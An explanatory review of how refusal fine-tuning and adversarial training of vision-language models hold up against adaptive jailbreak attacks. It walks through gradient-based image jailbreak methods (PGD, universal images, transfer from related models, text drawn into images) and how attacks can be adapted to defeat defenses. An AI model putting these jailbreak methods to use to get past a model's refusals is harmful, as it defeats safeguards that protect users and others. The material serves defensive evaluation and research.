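# How trained defenses of vision-language models have held up against adaptive attackers

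## Trained defenses and what makes an attack adaptive

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most VLMs join a large language model to a second network, the vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors that the language model can process. Developers train VLMs to refuse harmful requests, much as they train text-only chatbots. Since 2023 researchers have shown that attaching a specially computed image to a request can make a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. An input that gets past a model's refusals is called a jailbreak, and an input computed to make a neural network fail is called an adversarial example.

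Developers can defend a vision-language model by adding safeguards around it, such as a filter on incoming images or a warning in the prompt, or by training it further. A trained defense changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) separates such defenses from methods that tune parameters while the model is in use and from methods that only clean up the input. Most trained defenses for these models use refusal fine-tuning or adversarial training. The two are meant to provide different kinds of protection, and an attacker who knows which one a developer used can plan the attack around it.

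### How an image reaches the language model

Most of the attacks listed in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) were tested on LLaVA, an open-source model with a simple design. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it by connecting the language model Vicuna to the image encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder turns an image into feature vectors. A projection matrix then converts each of them into a vector of the same length as a word embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a piece of text. The language model processes these "visual tokens" in one sequence with the user's question.

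The successor model, LLaVA-1.5, replaced the single matrix with a small network (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). It works on images of 336 by 336 pixels (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026), and the encoder turns each image into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). So an image takes up as much of the language model's input as several hundred pieces of text.

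Liu and colleagues kept the weights of LLaVA's CLIP encoder frozen throughout training. They first trained only the projection, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the projection and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behavior to instruction tuning and little to the architecture. The frozen encoder is a safety liability because, as Ye and colleagues point out, it gets no safety training. They add that tuning the language model can weaken the refusals it learned earlier.

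Images are also easier than text for attackers to adjust gradually. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a word can't be changed slightly, whereas pixel values have 256 levels per color channel, which is close enough to continuous for calculus to work. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, therefore treated each of several VLMs as a single differentiable function from the pixels to the scores that the language model gives each possible next token. A computer can then calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel value would raise or lower the probability of the answer the attacker wants. For a LLaVA-1.5 image, the gradient contains about 339,000 numbers, all computed in a single backward pass through the network. The attacker shifts the pixels accordingly and repeats the process.

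Carlini and colleagues used adversarial images to make LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA-Adapter produce toxic text of their choosing in 100% of attempts. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared their image attack with a search over words that had the same objective and number of iterations. The word search took about 12 times as much computation. They also calculated that a 224-by-224 image, which fills 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, can take about 10^362507 different values, while 32 words from a dictionary of ten thousand allow at most 10^128 combinations.

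### Refusal fine-tuning

Refusal fine-tuning trains a model further on harmful requests paired with refusals. The supervised version raises the probability that the model gives a specified safe reply to a harmful image and question. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) presents VLGuard as the first safety fine-tuning dataset for VLMs. Its training set has 2,000 images.

The other version uses preferences. Each training example holds a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the model learns to widen the gap between them. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which the makers of a dataset called SPA-VL applied to VLMs. Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, write its loss in a form equivalent to this:

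$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{f_\theta(Y_p \mid x)}{f_{ref}(Y_p \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{f_\theta(Y_r \mid x)}{f_{ref}(Y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the image and question, Y_p the preferred (safe) answer, Y_r the rejected (harmful) one, f_θ the model being trained and f_ref a fixed reference copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss penalizes drifting from the reference. The loss falls when the model makes the safe answer more likely, and the harmful answer less likely, than the reference copy does.

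In both versions the images are fixed before training starts. The model learns to refuse inputs like those in the dataset, but the loss doesn't cover other images close to those examples. Weng and colleagues similarly attribute the weakness of such training under white-box attack to its reliance on patterns in the training data, since the attacker works from the model's internals. The VLGuard paper, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, describes its method as an initial safety layer and concedes that more sophisticated attacks could still jailbreak the models.

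### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker into the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formula that the field still uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack. It holds the weights θ fixed and searches an allowed set S for the perturbation δ that makes the loss L on input x and correct output y as large as possible. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to make the loss on these worst-case inputs small, averaged over the data. The two steps then repeat, because changing the weights changes which inputs are worst.

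For a VLM, the "correct output" can be a refusal. Weng and colleagues combine the two recipes in ADPO. The inner step searches for the image change that makes the rejected, harmful answer most probable, and the outer step trains the model to prefer the safe answer on the changed image. Other researchers train only the vision encoder and don't mention refusals. According to Fu, TeCoA trains CLIP to match attacked images with the right text labels. FARE uses no labels and trains the encoder to keep an attacked image's features close to the original CLIP's features for the clean image. This suits a VLM because its projection and language model were trained on the original CLIP's features.

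Making encoders robust in this way lowers their accuracy on ordinary images. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of common objects, the original CLIP in Fu's comparison classifies 85.7% of clean images correctly and 14.7% of attacked ones. TeCoA reaches 71.7% clean and 55.5% attacked, and FARE reaches 81.0% and 50.7%. The attacked figures come from a single attack method, so they are upper limits that a better attack could lower.

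The attack in that comparison, and in much of the literature, is projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it reads:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only its sign for each pixel, and changes each pixel by a small amount α in that direction. If the resulting image is outside the allowed set, the projection Π replaces it with the nearest allowed image. A jailbreak uses the same procedure with a different goal, usually to raise the probability of a harmful answer. A later variant, APGD, sets the step size automatically.

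The allowed set S is normally a perturbation budget, a cap on how much any pixel value may change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each color channel of each pixel change by up to eight of its 256 levels, which a viewer will hardly notice. Even small budgets do a lot of damage to undefended models. Fu notes that CLIP's predictions already collapse at 1/255.

Whether an attacker has reason to stay within the budget depends on who the attacker is. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who sends the image directly and has no reason to hide anything, from a third party who plants an image for an honest user's assistant to read and may need to hide the attack. The budget makes some sense for the planted image, but for the malicious user it is a convention, inherited from research on image classifiers, that makes results comparable. Qi and colleagues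 accordingly ran their attack both with and without a budget.

The min-max formula is appealing because it comes with a guarantee. If the loss is small for every perturbation in S, no attack within S can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues contrast this with defenses built to stop specific known attacks. But the guarantee depends on solving the inner maximum, which PGD only approximates. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, found that the final losses were nearly all alike, and conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. They also granted that isolated, worse perturbations might exist. Their evidence comes from small classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and the better photograph classifier still got only 46% of images right under attack. Experiments are needed to tell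 whether this evidence carries over to a model with billions of weights and open-ended text output.

### Access and scoring

An attacker's options depend on which model weights they have. A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients directly. A grey-box attacker has only the weights of a related model, such as the public CLIP encoder inside an otherwise private VLM. A black-box attacker has no weights and can only send inputs and read the answers.

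Papers use the terms "grey-box" and "black-box" differently. Ye and colleagues classify attacks computed on stand-in models as grey-box, whereas Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, classify transfer from such models as a black-box technique. That partly explains why Jain and colleagues count only 4 grey-box studies out of 65, with 36 black-box, 16 white-box and 9 mixed. Because two papers can use the same term for attackers of quite different strength, it helps to check which weights the attacker had.

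Researchers usually report a test's result as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The rate depends heavily on the judge. A keyword judge searches the answer for listed harmful words or stock refusal phrases. It takes little compute and anyone can repeat it, but it misreads context. Carlini and colleagues used one and found a handful of cases where the model produced an insult and then took it back as a joke, which the judge still counted as a success. A judge that searches only for refusals also counts gibberish as a success.

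A classifier judge is another model that reads the answer and labels it harmful or harmless. It handles context better and can label thousands of answers, but its mistakes become errors in the ASR, and two classifiers may disagree about the same transcript. Human judges are slow but remain the standard for checking the other methods. Qi and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of their example instructions and sorted them by hand into refusals and compliance.

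ASR can also depend on whether the attacker optimizes one universal image for all requests or a new image for each. Weng and colleagues run both attacks on 200 harmful requests. A low ASR against the universal image is weaker evidence of safety, because it is harder to find one image that works for every request.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed set of attack inputs made without reference to the defense. The set may be a benchmark of harmful images, or adversarial images computed on the undefended model and reused against the defended one. Static tests are useful for comparing models on equal terms and for catching a defense that does nothing, but they don't test what happens when an attacker changes the attack in response to the defense.

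An adaptive attack is designed or rerun with knowledge of the defense it faces. Attackers can adapt to a defended VLM in three ways. The first is to re-optimize the image by running PGD against the defended model's weights. This requires white-box access and directly tests any claim that the model resists pixel perturbations.

Attackers can also change the attack family, or method of attack. Instead of altering pixels by tiny amounts, an attacker might draw the request as text inside the picture or reword the question. This requires no access to the model's weights, and it exploits inputs the defense did not cover. Large letters across an image lie far outside a perturbation budget of 8/255, so adversarial training at that budget gives no assurance against them. Similarly, a model that has learned to refuse drawn text may not have seen optimized noise in training.

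Attackers can also compute the image on a model related to the target and send it to the target unchanged. The related model might be the original VLM from which the developer made the defended one, or just the same vision encoder. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) reports high success against several VLMs with images computed using the vision encoder alone. This approach is close to static testing, since images replayed from an undefended model are transferred images too. The attack becomes adaptive when the attacker chooses or prepares the related model with the defense in mind.

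A successful adaptive attack proves that a harmful input exists within the rules of the test, but a failed one may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Carlini and colleagues used a method from Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) to tell these explanations apart for text attacks. They used brute force to find inputs that made the small language model GPT-2 produce a rare output, then tested whether published attacks could find any such input. A solution existed in every case, but the better attack found one in only 11.1% of cases, or 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. The failure of that attack would therefore be weak evidence that a defense works.

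### A linear example

A model whose input is two numbers shows how a static test can go wrong. Suppose it multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and refuses whenever the score is positive. One harmful input scores 0.5, so the model refuses it. The attacker may change each number by at most 0.2.

With weights (2, -1), the attacker lowers the score most by decreasing the first coordinate by 0.2 and increasing the second by 0.2. The score drops by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6, to -0.1, and the model complies. For a linear score, a single step against the sign of the gradient finds this optimum, and the largest possible drop is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

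Now the developer retrains and gets weights (-1, 2), with the constant adjusted so that the clean input still scores 0.5. When he replays the stored perturbation, it raises the score by 0.6, to 1.1, and the model refuses more firmly than it did on the clean input. But the absolute values of the weights still add up to 3, so a new perturbation of the same size can lower the score by 0.6. An attacker who reads the new weights reverses both signs of the perturbation, raising the first coordinate and lowering the second, and the score falls to -0.1 again.

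Suppose the developer had arrived at weights (1, 1) instead. Their absolute values add up to 2, so no permitted change can lower the score by more than 0.4. The lowest possible score is then 0.1, so the model still refuses under any attack within the budget.

| Weights | Clean score | Score with the stored perturbation | Lowest score within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, -1) | 0.5 | -0.1 | -0.1 |
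| (-1, 2) | 0.5 | 1.1 | -0.1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Retraining to (1, 1) removed the weakness, at least for this input and budget, while retraining to (-1, 2) only moved it. The static test ranks the two models in the wrong order, giving 1.1 to the one that fails and 0.5 to the one that withstands the attack.

The same example illustrates the other two moves. An attacker who cannot see the weights (-1, 2) but has a related model with weights (-2, 3) will compute the same perturbation, because only the signs matter, and it will work on the target unchanged. The weights (1, 1) are safe only within the original budget, and an attacker who can shift each coordinate by 0.3 brings the score down to -0.1 again. With two weights, anyone can check the worst case by adding up their absolute values. No such sum exists for a VLM, so the evidence for a trained defense consists largely of the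 attacks people have tried on it.

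## White-box experiments on models trained to refuse

Developers who train a vision-language model to refuse usually attack it themselves before they publish. The attack success rates they report range from near zero to near 100%, and much of the variation comes from the choice of attack. Models trained to refuse with supervised learning do badly when an attacker has the weights and searches directly for inputs that make the model comply. ADPO and SafeMLLM, both from 2025, include an attack in the refusal training, and their developers measured success rates close to zero. Those low rates are stronger evidence of robustness if the developers tried hard to break their own models.

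### VLGuard and SPA-VL

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* introduced VLGuard after testing LLaVA-1.5 and its underlying language model, Vicuna, on harmful requests. The requests were text only, with a short extra instruction attached. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to refuse 49.8% of them, and the LLaVA model built from it failed to refuse 74.2%. A classifier flagged 247 unsafe examples in LLaVA's training data, but retraining without them lowered the rate only to 63.5%, so the developers concluded that a VLM needs refusal training of its own.

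About half of VLGuard's training images are themselves harmful, such as hateful memes and deceptive advertisements, and each of these comes with one question and a refusal. Each harmless image comes with two questions, one to answer and one to refuse, so the model has to consider the question as well as the image. GPT-4 with vision wrote the roughly 3,000 question-answer pairs, and its refusals explain what is wrong with the request.

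The least compute-intensive way to use the dataset is to fine-tune a finished model on it together with 5,000 ordinary examples, which took the developers under an hour on two GPUs. The ordinary examples make the model less likely to refuse harmless questions. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After fine-tuning, it answered 80.8% with the ordinary examples included and only 41.6% without them.

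The training worked well against attacks that don't require access to the model's weights. FigStep, which draws the harmful request as text inside the picture, succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B in 90.4% of cases before training and in none afterwards. Refusal training on text alone only reduced FigStep's success rate to 87.0%, so the improvement depended on the images in the dataset. The success rate of the extra-instruction attack fell less, from 78.3% to 13.1%.

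The developers also ran one white-box attack, the image attack of Qi and colleagues, with a budget of 16/255. The adversarial image made the fine-tuned models more toxic than they were with a benign image, but still less toxic than the original LLaVA under the same attack. The developers had expected the increase, since an attacker can use the new weights to find a new image, and they left white-box defense to future work. VLGuard's published claim is therefore limited to black-box attacks.

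SPA-VL supplies training data for the other recipe, DPO. Weng and colleagues name SPA-VL and VLGuard as examples of the prevailing approach, which applies safety training to a finished VLM. They used both recipes as baselines for their own defense.

Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran an outside test of VLGuard in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*. They were proposing a competing defense, SafeMLLM, but they attacked the LLaVA models that VLGuard's developers had released, so a poor reimplementation can't explain the result. Using the attack of Qi and colleagues, this time without a budget, they confirmed the developers' finding. The attack's success rate fell from 42.5% to 10.0% on the 7B model and from 55.0% to 7.5% on the 13B model.

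The next attack, ImgJP, searches for one image that makes the model comply with many different requests. It succeeded in 36% of cases against the VLGuard-trained 13B model, down from 59% for the undefended one, and in 88% against the VLGuard-trained 7B model, up from 75%. Each figure depends on a single optimized image, so a lucky search may explain why the 7B model did worse after training. Even so, a model that complies with 88% of requests has no useful defense against this attack.

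Both attacks use one image for all requests, so universality can't explain the difference in their results. Qi and colleagues' attack searches for an image that makes a collection of toxic sentences probable, in the hope that the model will then comply with requests, but it uses no requests during the search. ImgJP optimizes the image directly for compliance with requests. This may be why it does so much better against a refusal-trained model, which has learned to react to requests. VLGuard's developers had tested Qi and colleagues' attack and found that the trained model stays safer than the original, but this finding does not extend to ImgJP on the 7B model.

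### How ADPO works

ADPO keeps the preference training and adds an attacker in two places. Weng and colleagues used it to train on 200 harmful image-text pairs and 500 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data.

ADPO first differs from ordinary DPO in its reference model. Ordinary DPO uses the VLM as it stood before preference training, while ADPO uses a copy of that VLM that has been through adversarial training with PGD. This training treats the safe answer as the correct output and adds a second loss on ordinary examples so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

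The second place is the preference loss. The developers compute a new worst-case image change δ* at every training step and evaluate the model being trained on the attacked image, while the reference sees the clean one. If m stands for the log of the ratio between the probability of the safe answer and that of the harmful answer, their loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{ADPO} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[m_\theta(x+\delta^*) - m_{AT}(x)\big]\Big), \qquad m(x) = \log\frac{f(Y_p \mid x)}{f(Y_r \mid x)}$$

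where θ marks the model being trained and AT the adversarially trained reference. The loss falls when the model prefers the safe answer under attack by a wider margin than the reference does without one.

An invented example shows why the reference matters. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model being trained has a margin of 5 on an attacked image, so it already favors refusal. An ordinary reference that favors the harmful answer might have a margin of -10. The difference is then 15 and the loss is 0.20, so further training does little to raise the model's margin. An adversarially trained reference might have a margin of 20, which makes the difference -15 and the loss 1.70, so training continues to raise the margin substantially.

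The developers trained two partial versions to separate the effects of the two parts. AR-DPO uses the adversarially trained reference model but computes the loss on clean images. AT-DPO computes the loss on attacked images but uses an ordinary reference model.

### The ADPO results

Weng and colleagues tested with 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and used its classifier as the judge. Their universal attack came from Qi and colleagues, and their per-request attack is called MMPGDBlank. They added three sets of black-box attacks from the MultiTrust benchmark: jailbreak prompts drawn into images, a mixture of published image-text attacks, and jailbreak prompts sent as text beside a related image. The last column, MM-Vet, measures the quality of answers to ordinary questions about images, and higher is better. All other columns give attack success rates in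 percent.

| Training | Universal image | Image per request | Drawn text | Image-text mixture | Text jailbreak | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5-7B**, undefended | 64.5 | 84.0 | 22.2 | 55.1 | 42.0 | 29.9 |
| Supervised refusals | 19.0 | 76.0 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| DPO | 12.0 | 33.0 | 0.7 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 28.9 |
| AR-DPO | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| AT-DPO | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 28.9 |
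| ADPO | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 |
| **LLaVA-1.6-7B**, undefended | 33.5 | 48.5 | 8.5 | 58.3 | 56.2 | 43.1 |
| Supervised refusals | 6.5 | 22.5 | 2.0 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 40.0 |
| DPO | 2.0 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 27.1 | 38.3 |
| AR-DPO | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 38.0 |
| AT-DPO | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 21.3 | 38.9 |
| ADPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the per-request attack succeeded on 168 of 200 requests against the undefended model, 152 after supervised refusal training, 66 after ordinary DPO and 1 after ADPO. Supervised training cut the universal image's success rate from 64.5% to 19.0%, so testing with that image alone would have made the training look like a decent defense.

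The developers trained the models in the supervised and DPO rows themselves, so those rows are evidence about the two recipes, not about the released VLGuard and SPA-VL models. The comparison between the rows also isn't quite fair, because according to the training settings, the supervised model went through its data twice and the DPO model ten times. On LLaVA-1.5, the supervised loss also gave ordinary examples 30 times the weight of refusals, compared with 0.6 times on LLaVA-1.6, where supervised training did much better. The 76.0% figure therefore probably understates how well supervised refusals can work, but they aren't strong under any of these settings. On InternVL2-8B, a VLM from another developer, the weight was 0.4 and the per-request attack still succeeded in 49.5% of cases, down from 65.5%. Yin and colleagues likewise measured 88% on a released VLGuard model.

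The partial versions of ADPO show that most of its robustness on LLaVA-1.5 comes from the reference model. AR-DPO alone brings the per-request rate down to 1.0% and beats full ADPO on the universal image, even though its preference loss uses no attacked images. In ordinary DPO, the trained model starts as a copy of the reference. If Weng and colleagues did the same, AR-DPO inherits weights that were already adversarially trained. Their main comparison has no row for the reference model by itself, so it's hard to tell how much the preference stage adds.

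The reference model also accounts for most of the loss in general ability. AR-DPO has the lowest MM-Vet score of the LLaVA-1.5 models, 23.3, while AT-DPO scores 28.9, the same as ordinary DPO. On LLaVA-1.6, AT-DPO does better against per-request images (3.5% versus 8.5%), but AR-DPO does far better against text jailbreaks (2.4% versus 21.3%). In the first version of their paper, the developers attributed the second gap to AT-DPO perturbing only images, so that its training may not carry over to text attacks. ADPO, which combines the two, also does worse against text jailbreaks than AR-DPO alone, at 8.4%.

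During training, the developers also tried attacking the model's internal activations at four layers of the language model instead of attacking the image. They hoped this would defend against attacks through both text and images.

| Per-request success rate (%) | AR-DPO | AT-DPO | ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, perturbing images | 1.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, perturbing activations | 2.5 | 31.5 | 2.0 |
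| LLaVA-1.6, perturbing images | 8.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6, perturbing activations | 11.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 |

The main results give 0.0 for ADPO on LLaVA-1.6 and this comparison gives 0.5, a difference of one request. On LLaVA-1.5, the activation version of AT-DPO is hardly better than ordinary DPO, whose rate was 33.0%. Perturbing activations also didn't help against text jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6, where ADPO's rate rose from 8.4% to 24.9%. It did preserve more of that model's ability, with an MM-Vet score of 42.6 against 37.6. The developers first suspected overfitting to particular patterns in the activations. In the published version they argue that perturbed activations cover fewer of the changes a real attacker would make to an image, but they tested neither explanation.

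### How far the ADPO result reaches

Weng and colleagues do not say explicitly whether they computed new images against each trained model. They presumably did, since they call both optimized attacks white-box and describe an attacker who exploits the model's own internals. They also do not report the perturbation budget or the number of steps.

The supervised row makes it more likely that the images were re-optimized against the trained model. That model refuses almost every request drawn as text, but 76.0% of the per-request images succeed against it. Images stored from the undefended LLaVA could reach that rate only if nine in ten of the successful ones still worked after the refusal training. This evidence is only suggestive, because light fine-tuning can leave a model similar enough for old images to keep working. If the images were stored ones, the 0.5% would be a static result, and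 training might have changed which images work without removing the weakness.

Even assuming the attacks were re-optimized, the test closely resembles the training. Of the 200 harmful training pairs, 80 come directly from HarmBench's image-text requests, and the other 120 use or build on its set of prompts for adversarial training. The test requests come from a different part of HarmBench, so the model may not have seen them, but they share a source and a judge with the training pairs. The developers used PGD for both training and testing. Forty of the training prompts came with blank images, and MMPGDBlank, judging by its name, also starts from a blank image. The results therefore show that ADPO resists more attacks of the kind used in its training. That is an achievement, since ordinary DPO could not do it even with longer training, but it is a narrower claim than robustness to "worst-case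 adversarial perturbations", the phrase in the paper's abstract.

Some of the results show protection against attacks other than the one used in training. The strongest evidence comes from the MultiTrust text jailbreaks, which contain no optimized image or drawn text. ADPO cut their success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 42.0% to 0.2%. The other two MultiTrust sets are weaker evidence because their attacks use images with drawn text or images from a text-to-image model, and 80 of the training examples were images of these kinds.

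The developers also trained AT-DPO with a one-step attack called FGSM and tested it against the usual per-request attack.

| Per-request success rate (%) | Trained with PGD | Trained with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 19.0 | 26.0 |

So the robustness doesn't depend on using the same procedure in training and in the test. The LLaVA-1.5 result is odd, however. A single FGSM step solves the inner maximum less well than PGD does, so in theory FGSM training should produce a weaker defense, yet nine fewer requests out of 200 got through than with PGD training. The difference may be chance, or the test attack may work poorly against the FGSM-trained model for some reason other than robustness. A longer attack would help to settle which.

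Other architectures give a less flattering picture than LLaVA.

| Per-request success rate (%) | Undefended | DPO | ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.0 | 33.0 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 48.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.5 | 33.5 | 9.0 |

On InternVL2, 18 of 200 requests (9%) still got through. This is a large improvement on 65.5%, but an attacker who tries eleven requests will succeed with about one on average.

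The training also made LLaVA-1.5 less useful. Its score on MM-Vet fell from 29.9 to 24.2, about a fifth, and its score on LLaVABench, a test of conversation and description, fell from 59.5 to 48.2. The developers blame the training target, one stock refusal sentence, for making the model overcautious. Overcaution might also explain part of the attacks' low success rate, because a model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more attacks.

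Their own follow-up largely answers this worry. They replaced the stock sentence with refusals written by GPT-4o that explain why the request is harmful. The MM-Vet score recovered to 29.2 and the LLaVABench score to 57.7, while the per-request attack still succeeded in only 0.5% of cases. Text jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often, at 3.2% instead of 0.2%. This suggests that overcaution explains little of ADPO's resistance to optimized images. The version with reasoned refusals is also the better defense to use in practice, although most of the headline comparisons concern the version with the stock sentence.

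The comparison with commercial models is much less persuasive. On the three MultiTrust sets, attacks succeeded on average 0.07% of the time against LLaVA-1.5 with ADPO, 4.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8.7% against GPT-4o and 49.4% against Gemini 2 Pro. But the attacks were fixed, and two of the three sets resemble ADPO's training examples. Refusing more often on a benchmark doesn't make LLaVA-1.5 with ADPO safer than GPT-4o, because anyone can use its open weights to search for new attacks.

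### SafeMLLM

Yin and colleagues designed SafeMLLM for an attacker who has the final weights. They state that the trained parameters and their gradients will be public, and their diagram of the experiment shows the attacker working on the fine-tuned model, so the attacks clearly ran on the final weights.

Their training attack directly optimizes vectors like those the language model would receive from an image, rather than the image's pixels. They place eight adversarial vectors before the question, standing in for an image, and eight after it, standing in for an adversarial text suffix. One term of the attack's objective raises the probability that the model begins to comply, and a second, contrastive term makes compliance more probable relative to refusal. The researchers added the second term because an attack that only encourages compliance can leave refusal probable enough that the model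 still refuses in the end.

The defense step reverses both terms. It holds the adversarial vectors fixed and trains the language model, along with the layer connecting it to the vision encoder, to refuse. It also includes ordinary image questions to keep the model useful. The two steps alternate for 250 rounds, using 100 harmful questions and 500 ordinary examples. Training one model takes about four hours on a single GPU.

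The approach saves much computation because the attack step would otherwise have to process an image's 576 vectors repeatedly. To check whether the shortcut reduced robustness, the researchers trained a second version against real adversarial images. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a training round took 84 seconds with images and 21 seconds with vectors. ImgJP then succeeded in 5% of cases against the version trained with images and 6% against the one trained with vectors. On the 13B model, its success rate was zero against both versions.

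In the main test, the researchers ran six published attacks on six VLMs. The LLaVA-1.5 results are below, with the 7B model before the slash and the 13B model after it.

| Attack | Undefended | VLGuard | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP (universal image) | 75 / 59 | 88 / 36 | 6 / 0 |
| Qi and colleagues (universal image) | 42.5 / 55 | 10 / 7.5 | 0 / 0 |
| GCG (optimized text suffix) | 62 / 64 | 79 / 26 | 0 / 0 |
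| AutoDAN (optimized rewording) | 89 / 76 | 81 / 61 | 1 / 0 |
| FigStep (text drawn in the image) | 40 / 46 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MM-SafetyBench (generated image with keywords) | 21.6 / 29.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Yin and colleagues measured a 40% success rate for FigStep against the undefended 7B model, while the VLGuard paper reported 90.4% for the same attack on the same model. The VLGuard paper counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Yin and colleagues used 50 questions instead of 500 and asked GPT-4 whether the answer contained real harmful content.

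This is a better test of generalization than ADPO's. The harmful training questions come from a different collection than the test requests, and the training attack alters vectors while the test attacks alter pixels and words. The image attacks also had no perturbation budget, so a small budget can't explain the defense's success. The models' average usefulness hardly suffered. On MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 32.2 to 32.5 and the 13B model from 36.0 to 37.8. InstructBLIP-7B dropped only from 29.8 to 29.1 overall, but its score for reading text in images fell from 22.6 to 13.5.

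Tests on LLaVA reveal little about why SafeMLLM works. The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and reran the ImgJP attack on the 13B models. On LLaVA, no removal raised the attack's success rate above 1%, which they attribute to the safety training already present in Vicuna. On InstructBLIP, leaving out the vectors in front of the question raised the rate from 0% to 23%, and leaving out the contrastive terms raised it to 18%. CAT, a rival method that hardens the language model against perturbed text embeddings before connecting it to the vision encoder, did nearly as well as SafeMLLM on LLaVA, with ImgJP success rates of 9% and 4%. On MiniGPT-4-13B, ImgJP succeeded against CAT in half of all cases and never succeeded against SafeMLLM.

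The tests leave a gap in the evidence for the white-box claim because both optimized image attacks are universal, meaning that one image is used across many requests. Yin and colleagues computed the ImgJP image on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 others, so it had to work on requests it was never fitted to. An attacker with the weights can instead compute a new image for each request, as in MMPGDBlank. The universal results don't show whether SafeMLLM's 6% on the 7B model would be much higher under such an attack.

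The other gap is in the attack's objective. The researchers argue that a strong attack should discourage refusal as well as encourage compliance, and they built their training attack to do both. ImgJP, which they used for testing, only encourages compliance, so by their own reasoning it is weaker than an attack they knew how to write. The obvious adaptive test would have been an image attack with the contrastive term, but none of the six attacks they ran was designed with SafeMLLM in mind. They ran each one with the settings from its original publication, which they say ensures optimal settings. However, those settings were tuned on undefended models, and a hardened model may require a longer search or a different starting point.

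### Random noise in refusal training

Robust-VLGuard adds random noise to the images used in refusal training. This takes less compute than adversarial training because it skips the inner maximization, the search for the perturbation that most increases the model's loss. But that search protects the model against an attacker who optimizes their input, and random noise does not replace it.

For a linear score, as in the two-weight example, the worst perturbation lowers the score by the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the signs of the changes are random, most of their effects cancel out, and the typical effect is only the budget times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For n weights of equal size, the worst case is √n times the typical random case. A LLaVA-1.5 image has about 339,000 pixel values, which gives a factor of about 580. Training a linear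 model with that many inputs on random noise would therefore typically use perturbations with less than a five-hundredth of the effect of the one PGD finds in a single step.

The arithmetic gives a strong reason to expect little protection from noise training, although a VLM isn't linear and the training might smooth it in ways that also make PGD harder. Tests with noisy images, or with adversarial images stored from another model, can't outweigh that reason. To show that noise training protects against a white-box attacker, its developers would have to rerun the optimization on the final weights and see it fail.

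### What developers can learn from attacking their own models

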